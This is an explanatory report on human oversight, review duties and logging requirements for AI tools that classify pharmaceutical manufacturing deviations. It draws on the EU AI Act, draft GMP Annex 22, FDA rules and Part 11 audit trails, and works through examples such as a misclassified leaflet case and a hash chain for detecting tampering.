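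Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, including spotting anomalies. To understand the system, the reviewer of the leaflet case should be able to see that the model was trained mainly on sterile manufacturing data and had no access to the batch record. Monitoring needs a second view, such as a chart of proposed and final classes by site. That chart would have shown the pattern in Bhandari's case, provided someone had been assigned to check it.

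Under point (b), overseers must be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. On a literal reading, the minimum is a reminder on the screen. A more specific reminder would tell the reviewer what to compare: "The tool proposed LOW. The report mentions a leaflet for another strength. Check the dose before you accept." This only works when the software can identify the discrepancy, and reviewers may come to assume that a report without a warning has no problems.

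Under point (c), reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, and even a one-word class can be ambiguous. "Low, 92%" could mean that the model is 92% confident, that 92% of similar past cases were low, or that the class was right in 92% of tests. The provider has to tell the reviewer which. The screen should also define "low" in the plant's own terms, so that nobody reads it as a low probability of recurrence when the procedure means low severity.

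Under point (d), the reviewer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These powers need different controls. Overriding means changing the class, for example from "low" to "high", before signing. Reversing means reopening a case after approval, perhaps when two more affected batches turn up. Not using the tool means classifying the case without it, which is difficult if the software fills in the class before the reviewer opens the report. If accepting the suggested class takes one click but changing it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the reviewer is allowed to change it but has a strong reason not to.

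Point (e) requires a way to intervene in the system's operation or to stop it in a safe state. For the deviation tool, this could be a control that suspends suggestions for one site or for the whole company. In the safe state, the class field would be empty and people would work through the queue by hand. It would be unsafe for the tool to mark every case "low" while offline. A reviewer without permission to suspend the tool should at least know who has it and how to reach them that day.

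### What the overseer needs from the provider and the employer

An overseer cannot get most of this from the screen alone. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures. The instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output. If accuracy differs greatly between packing and sterile sites, an overall accuracy of 95% would be a poor basis for deciding how closely to check a packing case.

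Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. In the leaflet case, competence means knowing how a packing line works, which a course on AI will not teach. Training should include cases that this tool gets wrong. Authority means that the reviewer can choose "high" even if this delays a shipment. The Act does not set a minimum time per case, but support seems inadequate if the reviewer has two minutes to read a ten-page file.

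These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, so it already covers the ordinary deviation tool. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy and take account of people's knowledge and experience and the context of use. Companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

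The new Article 4 is easier to satisfy with a generic online course. A plant that wants its reviewers to catch errors should still test whether they know the tool's limits, because a certificate of attendance does not prove the competence that Article 26(2) would require of them if the tool were high-risk.

### Whether awareness is enough

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) first criticize the wording of point (b). The Act names a psychological bias but requires only that providers enable overseers to be aware of it, and does not directly require anyone to reduce it. A reviewer who remembers the training can still accept "low" out of automation bias at the end of a long shift.

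They also object to how the Act divides responsibility. Article 14 places the awareness requirement on the provider, although automation bias also depends on working conditions. The provider designs the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets, how much time they have and whether a manager complains when they override the tool. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose suitable people but does not mention automation bias.

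Their third difficulty is enforcement. As in Bhandari's case, a wrong approval does not by itself prove automation bias. An authority would need some idea of what the reviewer would have decided without the suggestion, which ordinary records seldom show.

There is still a reasonable case for point (b). A law that prohibited automation bias would make companies answer for a mental process that nobody can observe in a single decision, whereas an authority can check whether the provider explained the risk and designed the screen with it in mind. Other provisions also support point (b). Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and Article 14(3) includes measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. If the provider's instructions set a maximum number of cases per reviewer, Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow them. The Act therefore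 lets a provider influence reviewers' working conditions, though a less careful provider can leave the limit out.

The practical guide on human oversight (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through the article's requirements one by one and suggests measures for meeting them. A company can use it as a starting point or compare its own design with it. The guide is not binding, though, and cannot turn a duty to enable awareness into a duty to achieve a given catch rate.

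Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that the legal requirement can draw on evidence about what works. This would be better than a national guide, because the Act presumes that a high-risk system complies with its requirements if it conforms to the relevant harmonised standards. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, on providers' quality management. The others were still in development. On the Act's text alone, Laux and Ruschemeier are right that a provider could do very little about the bias and still argue that it had complied with point (b), though it would find it harder to show that its system allowed effective oversight.

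### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has already heard a case about a company that said it only supplied advice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and said that its clients made the decisions.

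The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applicants with a poor score. Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank could not have explained it.

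Under the judgment, the operator error score may well be the decision in the sense of Article 22 if an outside firm calculates it and a plant declines to renew the contract of nearly everyone below 70, even if a supervisor signs each letter. If the plant calculates the scores itself, there is no second organisation and no comparable gap, so the main question is whether the supervisor really decides or only signs. The European Commission also looks at practice in its draft guidelines. One of its high-risk examples is a ride-hailing platform where humans formally oversee pay but appeals rarely change the result.

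The judgment does not cover the deviation tool's risk class. Article 22 protects people whose personal data a company processes, and only when the decision affects them seriously. "Low" describes leaflets and cartons, even if the report names the operator who found them. The patient who might take the wrong dose has no claim under Article 22 either, because nobody has processed that patient's data. The Court also did not interpret the AI Act or say what share of scores a company must accept before it is drawing strongly on them. Even where Article 22 applies, it allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, subject to safeguards.

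A plant that scores its operators would therefore need to show how supervisors use the scores. It could point to cases in which a supervisor looked at the underlying deviations, found that a faulty checklist explained them and set the score aside. Such cases would be good evidence of a human decision, while a signature under every score would not be.

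## What medicines and device quality rules expect of the reviewer

The AI Act sets few requirements for the deviation tool because making medicines is on neither of its high-risk lists, but GMP rules still apply. In the EU, draft Annex 22 of the GMP guide gives the most detailed expectations of the reviewer. In the United States, a 1978 regulation makes the quality unit responsible for what it approves, whatever software it used.

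### What draft Annex 22 covers

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a six-page text that would supplement Annex 11, on computerised systems. It deals with AI models in "critical" applications, which are those with a "direct impact" on patient safety, the quality of medicines or the integrity of data. It covers only models that learned their task from data, do not change during use (static) and always return the same output for the same input (deterministic).

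| Type of model | Critical use | Non-critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | Allowed, under the annex's clauses | Outside the annex |
| Keeps learning, or gives varying outputs | Companies should not use it | Outside the annex |
| Generative AI, including large language models | Companies should not use it | Qualified, trained staff are responsible for ensuring that outputs suit the intended use |

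The draft annex does not define "direct impact". ISPE (2025), an engineering society for the pharmaceutical industry, objected to this in its comments and warned that companies might interpret the annex too cautiously.

A plant should treat the deviation tool's suggested class as a critical output, because the class determines whether anyone checks the other cartons from that night. A manufacturer could argue that the tool is non-critical because a reviewer sets the class and a Qualified Person certifies the batch, so a wrong suggestion affects the tablets only indirectly. But two clauses of the draft deal with models that feed a human decision, and they would apply to almost nothing if a human decision were enough to make a use non-critical.

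On that reading, a frozen classifier trained on past deviations could meet the draft's conditions, but a language model that takes the report as input and outputs "low" could not, however carefully the reviewer checks the output.

The CAPA text is harder to classify. A draft that omits two affected batches can determine which cartons the plant examines, and it becomes a GMP record when signed, even though drafting looks like clerical work. A cautious plant could use a language model to tidy an investigator's written account, and leave people to set the scope of the investigation and choose the corrective action.

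### Less testing in return for a monitored reviewer

Clause 3.3 applies when a model gives input to a person's decision and "the effort to test such model has been diminished". The company should then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. The "operator" is the person who makes the decision, which in the leaflet case is the reviewer, not the person running the packing line.

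Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of this process. It may have to review or test every output following a procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

Sachin Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, reads the two clauses as a trade in which the company may test the model less if it makes the person a documented, monitored part of the process. Bhandari considers monitoring the person harder, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that someone reviews consistently.

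Suppose one plant tests its classifier on 2,000 past deviations from all its sites, while another uses 150 from a single site. The second plant would depend much more on its reviewers, and its description of intended use might include this:

> The tool proposes a risk class from the incident report, without using the batch record. For every deviation, the reviewer reads both documents, checks which other batches ran on the line, and decides the class. The reviewer is responsible for the class, even when it matches the tool's proposal.

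A process expert would be responsible for ensuring that the description is adequate, and the plant would have to approve it before acceptance testing. The draft gives no figure for how much testing a plant may omit, or for how well the reviewer must perform if it does.

Under the EU's GMP annex on sterile products, people who inspect filled vials by eye requalify at least once a year, commonly with sets of vials that include known defects. A plant could test the people who review AI suggestions in the same way, by adding known errors to the suggestions.

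Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, proposes a similar method, modelled on simulations in which staff at sterile plants do their normal work with a growth medium in place of the product, and the people and the process pass or fail together. Drapeau would qualify a reviewer for one use of one version of one system, and reassess when any of these changes. The test would check whether the reviewer can spot a fabricated reference, an unsupported causal claim or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. The ten principles on AI that EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2026 similarly call for performance assessments that cover the complete system, including how people interact with the AI.

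Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. The quality team in Bhandari's case already reviewed and approved every classification, yet the error lasted for months. Other clauses of the draft would have been more useful there. PIC/S suggests dividing a model's inputs into subgroups, for example by site, and wants the test data to include enough cases from each. It also wants companies to monitor whether the inputs still match the intended use. After the periodic review, Bhandari's client began to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site whose data it had not been trained on.

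A plant that reduces its testing should keep the tests for each site, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can do little to replace them.

### A baseline for the people

Under clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The plant therefore has to know how well its staff do the job without the model. According to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured this.

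The plant first has to decide what the tool replaces. If an investigator used to propose the class and the quality unit approved it, the tool replaces only the investigator's proposal. Comparing the tool's raw output with the old approved classes would be too strict, because two people worked on those classes. It would be too lenient to compare the tool's output after review with the investigator's unreviewed proposals.

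To measure the baseline, the plant could have several experts independently class 300 closed deviations without seeing the original class. Suppose the experts agree that 20 were high, and the investigators had originally proposed "high" for 18 of those. Suppose also that the investigators and the model each get 12 of the 300 wrong, so both are 96% accurate. If 10 of the model's 12 errors are on high deviations, it finds only half of the high deviations, while the investigators found 90%. The plant should therefore set a separate minimum for high deviations.

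Twenty cases are also too few for a firm conclusion, because 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99% at 95% confidence. The draft calls for enough data in every subgroup to give adequate statistical confidence, so the plant may need several years of deviations to measure performance on the high ones.

ISPE wants clause 4.3 to apply only where a direct comparison is possible, because AI may change the process too much to compare old and new. That could be true of a tool that adds new questions for the reporter. The objection is weak for the risk class, because the plant still uses the same three levels, low, medium and high.

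### When the model should not answer

Under clause 9.2, a model that predicts or classifies should have a threshold so that it gives a result only when suitable. If the confidence score is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided".

Suppose the model gives the leaflet report a score of 40% for low, 35% for medium and 25% for high. Without a threshold, the screen shows "low", although the model has barely distinguished between the classes. With a threshold of 60%, it shows "undecided" and the reviewer classes the deviation without a suggestion.

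A confidence threshold does not catch wrong suggestions that have high scores. For example, a model that has learned to treat reports without the word "sterile" as minor might wrongly label a packing deviation "low" with 95% confidence. Before relying on the threshold, the plant should use test cases from each site to check whether the model is right about as often as its scores imply.

### The dispute over generative AI

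At a conference in December 2025, Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting of Annex 22, explained inspectors' concerns that language models state false information confidently and that their training leads them to answer when they should admit uncertainty (McGhee, 2026, in *Innovation and Regulation*). Repeatability is another reason for the draft's exclusion. If a model can label the same report "high" in the test and "low" the next day, one successful test is poor evidence of what the reviewer will see.

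Drapeau expects that the exclusion may not survive, but gives four good reasons why the draft's controls fit language models badly:

- A company cannot inspect the training data of a vendor's model, so it cannot prove that its test cases were not in there.
- A model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.
- The probability that a model assigns to its next word is not the probability that the statement is true.
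- The vendor may change the model without the company being able to see that it has changed.

Industry wants controls that depend on the risk. ISPE asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications if a company evaluates it rigorously and justifies its use. It also objected to dividing applications into critical and non-critical, because the international guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree. EFPIA's *Application of AI in a GMP manufacturing environment* (2024), a position paper from the European drug industry federation, had already proposed judging AI by its context of use, how much it controls and how far people take part in the decision. Drapeau adds that GMP has always had to manage human variability, and does so through procedures, training, monitoring and named responsibility.

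Repeatability is the weaker part of the inspectors' case. A classifier that rates every packing deviation "low" is repeatable, but it misses any serious ones. A company that runs its own frozen copy of a language model can also remove most of the variation by setting it to choose the most probable word each time, but the draft would still exclude the model.

The problems with testing are more serious, though a plant can solve some of them, for instance by testing the model on deviations that occurred after the vendor finished training it. If the output is only a risk class, the plant can run several hundred such reports through the model repeatedly and count the errors, as it would for any classifier. A CAPA draft is harder to test because it may be wrong in dozens of ways, including by omission, and has no single correct version to compare it with. Industry's argument is therefore much stronger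 for risk classes than for CAPA drafts.

The two sides also disagree about human review, the most obvious safeguard. Alstrup questioned how effective it can be for large volumes of AI output, because research suggests that people become less vigilant when the AI is usually right. ISPE considers clause 10.5 too prescriptive and suggests that automated monitoring could flag anomalies, so that experts review outputs only when necessary. But if nobody looks at an unflagged "low" before it takes effect, the class is no longer advisory.

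### From the consultation to a final text

The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on Annex 22. McGhee gives 5,600, which may cover all three texts in the consultation, since Annex 11 alone drew about 2,900. Paris reported that the drafters had finished reviewing the Annex 22 comments by April 2026 and that opposition to a categorical ban on language models was a main theme.

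Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the European inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group was considering whether to judge a model by its impact on product quality and patient safety, and by how far a company can reduce the risks, instead of by whether its output is deterministic. According to McGhee, the group might also replace "critical" with language about high impact and low detectability.

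The deviation tool would be hard to place on that scale. A wrong class could have a high impact in both the leaflet case and Bhandari's, but a reviewer could detect the leaflet error from the incident report, while Bhandari's became visible only across several months of results.

EMA held its Annex 22 expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts gave evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group met in private on the second. According to EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the experts were asked what level and form of human oversight a company still needs once it has technical guardrails, and whether that is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. EMA also asked whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists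 speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics and allots 55 minutes to human oversight, including questions.

EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but does not appear to have published one by early December. The only public version of the text therefore still excludes generative AI. According to Drapeau, the inspectors' work plan calls for sending a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the early 2027 publication date in EMA's June minutes. Annex 22 is not in force, so a plant that uses a language model to propose risk classes today does not breach it, but the plant may have to replace the model next year.

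### The quality unit's duty in the United States

Under 21 CFR 211.22, the quality unit has the responsibility and authority to approve or reject components, packaging materials, labelling and drug products. It also has the authority to review production records to make sure that no errors have occurred or, if they have, that the company has fully investigated them. Paragraph (c) makes it responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect the identity, strength, quality and purity of the product.

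The regulation lets companies use software for drafting, but the quality unit remains responsible for approval. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 FDA cited paragraph (c) in a warning letter to a company that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. According to Potter in *Innovating Regulation*, Adam Fisher of FDA told a conference that month that the letter's main message was the need for human intervention, oversight and ultimate responsibility.

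Section 211.22 makes the quality unit equally responsible for a wrong class whether the tool was thoroughly tested or never tested, so the section contains no equivalent of the trade in Annex 22. It also sets no standard for how reviewers should check a suggestion or how many errors they should catch. Section 211.25 requires staff to have the education, training and experience for their assigned functions. A company could apply that to the leaflet case by requiring reviewers to have worked with packing lines.

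Under ISO 13485, which the US device rule now incorporates, device manufacturers must validate the software in their quality systems in proportion to its risk and ensure that their staff are competent. The standard has no clause on AI suggestions, so an infusion pump manufacturer would have to decide for itself how to show that its deviation tool and its reviewers work well together.

### Whether the user can check the basis

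US law does contain a test of whether a person is in a position to judge a software recommendation, but it concerns software for health professionals. In 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices or similar patterns.
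2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. If it shows the laboratory result, the dosing rule and the rule's source, the doctor can check whether the recommendation is right. A program that shows only "reduce dose" does not allow this check. It may still be lawful to sell, but it would be a medical device subject to FDA's device rules.

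FDA revised its guidance on this software in January 2026. It advises developers to describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the input data, the logic and the evidence for the recommendation. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data. Urgency matters too, because a doctor with only seconds to act cannot review the basis for a recommendation.

The test decides which clinical software counts as a medical device, so none of this governs factory tools. The deviation tool advises quality staff about a batch and would not be a device. Even if it passed the test, the quality unit would keep all its responsibilities under section 211.22.

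It is still a good design standard for advisories. In the leaflet case, the screen would show the sentence about the 50 mg leaflets, the plant's definition of each class and the reason for proposing "low". The reviewer could then see that the reason is wrong without knowing how the model calculated it. This also avoids much of the problem with generated explanations, because the reviewer checks the evidence against the plant's rule and does not have to rely on the model's explanation of how it reached the suggestion.

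The fourth condition covers only what the software makes possible. A reviewer with two minutes per case may never open the evidence, or may look only at what the tool displays. FDA's advice on missing data is therefore especially useful for the CAPA draft, where the screen should show that the tool did not check which other batches ran on the line that night.

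## What must be logged, and what a log can prove

A deviation record can look the same whether the reviewer checked every batch on the line or looked at nothing. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know at least what the software displayed and when. No rule in force expressly requires a company to keep suggestions from a tool like the deviation tool. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and this tool is very probably not one. Medicines rules require a history of the quality record and a valid signature on it, but they were written with human entries in mind. The best legal argument for keeping the suggestion rests on a single sentence in the EU's GMP chapter on documentation.

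### Automatic logs under the AI Act

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists three purposes: identifying situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty starts on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, the first in December 2027.

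The provider has to work out which fields serve those purposes. The variant of the tool that scores packing operators would be high-risk, and its provider could hardly trace a wrong score without the input deviation records, the resulting score and the model version. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, matches all three purposes to an inference log, which stores each run of the model with its details. It also suggests giving each dataset a unique identifier. With both, someone investigating Bhandari's case could have traced the packing site's low and medium classes to a training set with no packing reports.

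The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Article 12 record keeping* reproduces this list. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft company compliance notes, wrongly extends it to every high-risk system.

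Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts the scoring tool and the plant has no copy of its logs, the plant's own duty may cover very little, so the plant should secure access to the logs in its contract with the vendor.

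An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually supply some of the missing detail. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry. DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but lists the European version as a draft. iTeh's catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, gives 30 May 2027 as that standard's publication date.

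AI logging standards may not give companies a ready-made list of fields. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as a set of common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model, for use with a risk management system. Under the European draft, companies would also use risk management to identify the relevant events, according to the German engineering association VDE.

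### Part 11 and the unsaved suggestion

eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) applies to electronic records that another FDA regulation requires. Section 211.192 requires a written record of the investigation into an unexplained discrepancy, so an electronic deviation file normally falls under Part 11. No FDA regulation specifically requires a record of AI suggestions.

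Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that shows when "operator entries and actions" created, changed or deleted a record. Later changes must not hide earlier information. An AI suggestion that appears on the screen but never enters the record is not an operator's entry, so this clause probably does not cover it.

A small design choice can therefore determine whether the audit trail records the suggestion. Suppose the deviation tool shows "low" beside an empty field and the reviewer enters "high". The audit trail then starts with "high". If the tool instead saves "low" in the field and the reviewer changes it, the audit trail must preserve both values. Pre-filling the field gives a more complete record but makes it harder for the reviewer to classify the case independently. Saving the suggestion in a separate, permanent field avoids this trade-off.

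Section 11.50 requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. "Approval" is accurate for the risk class. For a CAPA text that a model drafted and the reviewer corrected, "authorship" would mislead, and "review and approval" is closer to what happened. But Part 11 does not define how thorough a review has to be before someone may sign for it.

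According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), FDA uses enforcement discretion for specified Part 11 provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, but not for the underlying regulations that require the records. A company that dropped its audit trail would still need to show that its investigation record was complete and genuine.

### What the EU's GMP texts add

Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, which still applies, companies should use a risk assessment to decide whether to keep an audit trail of GMP-relevant changes and deletions. They should also document the reason for each change or deletion.

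The draft revision is much stricter. PIC/S wants the audit trail to log all manual user interactions automatically, and to show who changed what, the old and new values, the time and the reason. The system should record this when each event happens, not at the end of the process. Software that writes the class into the record only at signature would therefore have to log the reviewer's choice of "high" separately, when the reviewer makes it.

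Even the draft would not clearly require logging the suggestion, because a model's output is not a manual user interaction. By contrast, under the same draft, an alarm log should contain the alarm's name and time, the time someone acknowledged it, that person's username and role, and any comment. This records both what the system displayed and what the person did. AI suggestions need the same kind of record, though the draft does not require this.

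If the tool saves its suggestion in the class field, the rule on reasons also means that a reviewer who changes "low" to "high" must explain the change, while one who accepts "low" only has to sign. A plant can remove this imbalance by asking for one sentence of reasoning in both cases.

The most helpful provision, in both the current and draft versions of Chapter 4, is that companies should define which electronic data count as raw data and include at least "all data on which quality decisions are based". If the reviewer accepts the tool's suggestion of "low", that suggestion seems to be part of the basis for the decision. A company could reply that the reviewer reached the same class independently from the incident report alone, but that would be hard to establish unless the reviewer had recorded a class before seeing the tool's.

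PIC/S's draft *Chapter 4* would also make the company accountable for the integrity of records that AI produces or processes. For derived data, it calls for enough traceability to reconstruct all the processing. A class that a model derives from an incident report is a good example of such data. Draft Annex 22 would add a duty to keep records of the human review where a company has tested the model less, but it does not list what those records must contain.

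Paris reported that the drafters had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 by April 2026, but the Irish medicines regulator still listed it as a draft guideline in May (HPRA, 2026).

### How long to keep the records

Suppose the reviewer signs the leaflet case on 11 January 2027, the Qualified Person certifies the batch on 1 February 2027, and the tablets expire on 31 December 2029. The minimum periods differ by years:

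| Rule | Minimum period | Earliest deletion | Binds the deviation tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Six months | 11 July 2027 | No, only high-risk systems |
| US drug records, 21 CFR 211.180 | One year after the batch expires | 31 December 2030 | Yes, for the deviation record |
| EU GMP Chapter 4, current version | One year after expiry or five years after certification, whichever is longer | 1 February 2032 | Yes, for the batch documentation |

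The current version of Chapter 4 introduced the five-year alternative. Previously, companies only had to count from the expiry date, according to *New EU GMP Guide Chapter 4 on Documentation*.

Under Part 11, the audit trail must be kept at least as long as the record it belongs to. The draft of Annex 11 would protect data, metadata and audit trails from change or deletion throughout the retention period. An AI log has no retention period of its own. If a plant treats the suggestion as raw data behind a quality decision, it should keep the suggestion as long as the deviation file. With a vendor's default retention period of six months, the plant would lose the suggestion more than four years too early.

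### A complete entry for the leaflet case

The table shows one log entry for a version of the deviation tool that uses a language model, searches the plant's documents and proposes a class and a CAPA draft. The reviewer enters their own class before seeing the tool's. "Required" means that Part 11 or the EU GMP guide in force calls for the information. "Implied" means that it follows from a more general rule, such as the one on raw data.

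| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality record | Deviation 0117, line 4 | Implied |
| User | Reviewer 17, quality unit | Required |
| Time | Suggestion displayed 10:05; class chosen 10:14 | Required for the choice; good practice for the display |
| Source-record version | Incident report, version 2, saved 09:41 | Implied |
| Retrieved documents | Classification procedure, version 6; deviations 0052 and 0088 | Implied if the reviewer accepts text that draws on them; otherwise good practice |
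| Model version | Deviation model 3.2 | Implied |
| Prompt version | Classification prompt 14 | Implied |
| Settings | Most probable word each time; limit of 600 words | Implied |
| Output as displayed | "LOW. Few cartons affected, tablets undamaged", and the full CAPA draft | Implied if accepted; good practice if rejected |
| Label shown | AI suggestion label, version 4 | Good practice; implied where Article 50(1) requires a notice |
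| Confidence | 71% for "low", not displayed | Good practice |
| First judgement | "High", entered 10:04 | Good practice |
| Final decision | Class "high"; CAPA draft rejected | Required for the class; good practice for the rejection |
| Reason | "Leaflet gives the dose for 50 mg tablets. A patient could take the wrong dose." | Required if the reviewer changes a saved class; otherwise good practice |
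| Signature | Printed name, 11 January 2027, 10:15, "approval of risk class" | Required |

A plant has to control changes to a GMP system and its configuration, so it should be able to work out from its change records which model version, prompt version and settings were in use. Recording them in each log entry removes the need to search the change records. It also reveals changes that bypassed the procedure, such as a vendor's unannounced update.

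The log should record which version of the incident report was used, a detail that is easy to forget. If somebody adds at 11:30, after the tool has proposed "low", that the leaflets were for another strength, a reader of the final file will wonder why the tool proposed that rating unless the log shows that the model, and perhaps the reviewer, worked from the earlier text.

The PIC/S draft would have the system log the confidence score for each prediction during testing, where applicable, but it has no matching clause for daily use. A classifier's score is still worth keeping in daily use. If later checks show that the tool was wrong in a third of the cases it rated above 90%, the plant knows it cannot rely on its confidence threshold.

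The first judgement is useful evidence only if the reviewer could not see the suggestion when entering it. In this entry, "high" at 10:04 shows that the reviewer had reached the right class independently. If the reviewer had first entered "high" and then signed "low" after the tool displayed its suggestion, that change would be better evidence that the tool influenced the decision than almost anything else in the file.

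### Why the output itself must be stored

A company can save space by storing only the inputs and rerunning the request when an inspector asks, but this is unreliable for a generative model. It works for a frozen classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, provided the company can still run it.

Such a model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and choosing one. Many systems choose partly at random, so if "retrain" has a probability of 55% and "inspect" has 40%, one run may recommend retraining the operator and the next may recommend inspecting the feeder. Once one word differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

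Even if the model always chooses the most probable word, its output can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from minute to minute, and when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses.

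By 2032, the vendor may also have retired the model, and the search may return a newer procedure or deviations that did not exist in 2027. Rerunning the model can't show what the reviewer saw at 10:05, but it is still a useful test of the model. If the company can run the same version on the leaflet report a hundred times and gets "low" in 60 of them, it learns something about the model's reliability.

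The log should therefore contain the text shown on screen, after any processing by the interface. If the model returned "LOW, but check other batches" and the software displayed only "LOW", the company needs both versions to find out where the warning disappeared.

### Joining the log to the deviation record

Even a good log is of little use if nobody can match its entries to the deviation records. Each log entry should contain the number and version of the deviation record, and the record should contain the number of the log entry. If the reviewer requests three suggestions, all three entries should point to the same record.

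Part 11 requires companies to link signatures to their records so that nobody can falsify a record by transferring a signature by ordinary means. The draft of Annex 11 adds that the system should either prevent changes to a signed record or clearly display the record as unsigned after any change. For the CAPA text, this should cover rewording by the software as well as by people.

FDA can inspect the computer systems as well as the records, and companies must be able to produce human-readable and electronic copies of the records. PIC/S would not accept flat, locked files as the electronic copy, because users should be able to search and sort the data. Someone could reconstruct the leaflet case from a folder of PDF screenshots, but could not use them to sort several months of classes by site, which is how the misclassified deviations reported in Pharmaceutical Online came to light.

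Under the draft, a contract with a vendor that hosts the log should include an exit strategy that lets the company retain control of its data. A plant can test the arrangement by picking a deviation from two years ago and asking the vendor to produce what the reviewer saw.

### A hash chain with three entries

An inspector also needs some assurance that nobody rewrote the log afterwards. A hash chain is one way to provide it. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from data. In a hash chain, the software uses each entry's hash to calculate the next one, so changing an early entry changes all the later hashes.

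A toy version is easy to check by hand. Each letter counts as its place in the alphabet, and the letters of the entry's main word are added up, so LOW is 12 + 15 + 23 = 50, HIGH is 32 and SIGNED is 58. Each new fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the word's total and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | After someone changes entry 1 to HIGH |
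|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool displays LOW | 3 × 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 | 32 |
| 2. Reviewer chooses HIGH | 3 × 50 + 32 = 182 | 82 | 28 |
| 3. Reviewer has SIGNED | 3 × 82 + 58 = 304 | 04 | 42 |

Suppose somebody changes the first entry from LOW to HIGH to hide the tool's mistake. HIGH gives a fingerprint of 32, but the stored fingerprint is 50, so a check exposes the change. A more careful forger would recalculate all three fingerprints and leave a chain with no internal errors, but the last fingerprint would then be 42 instead of 04.

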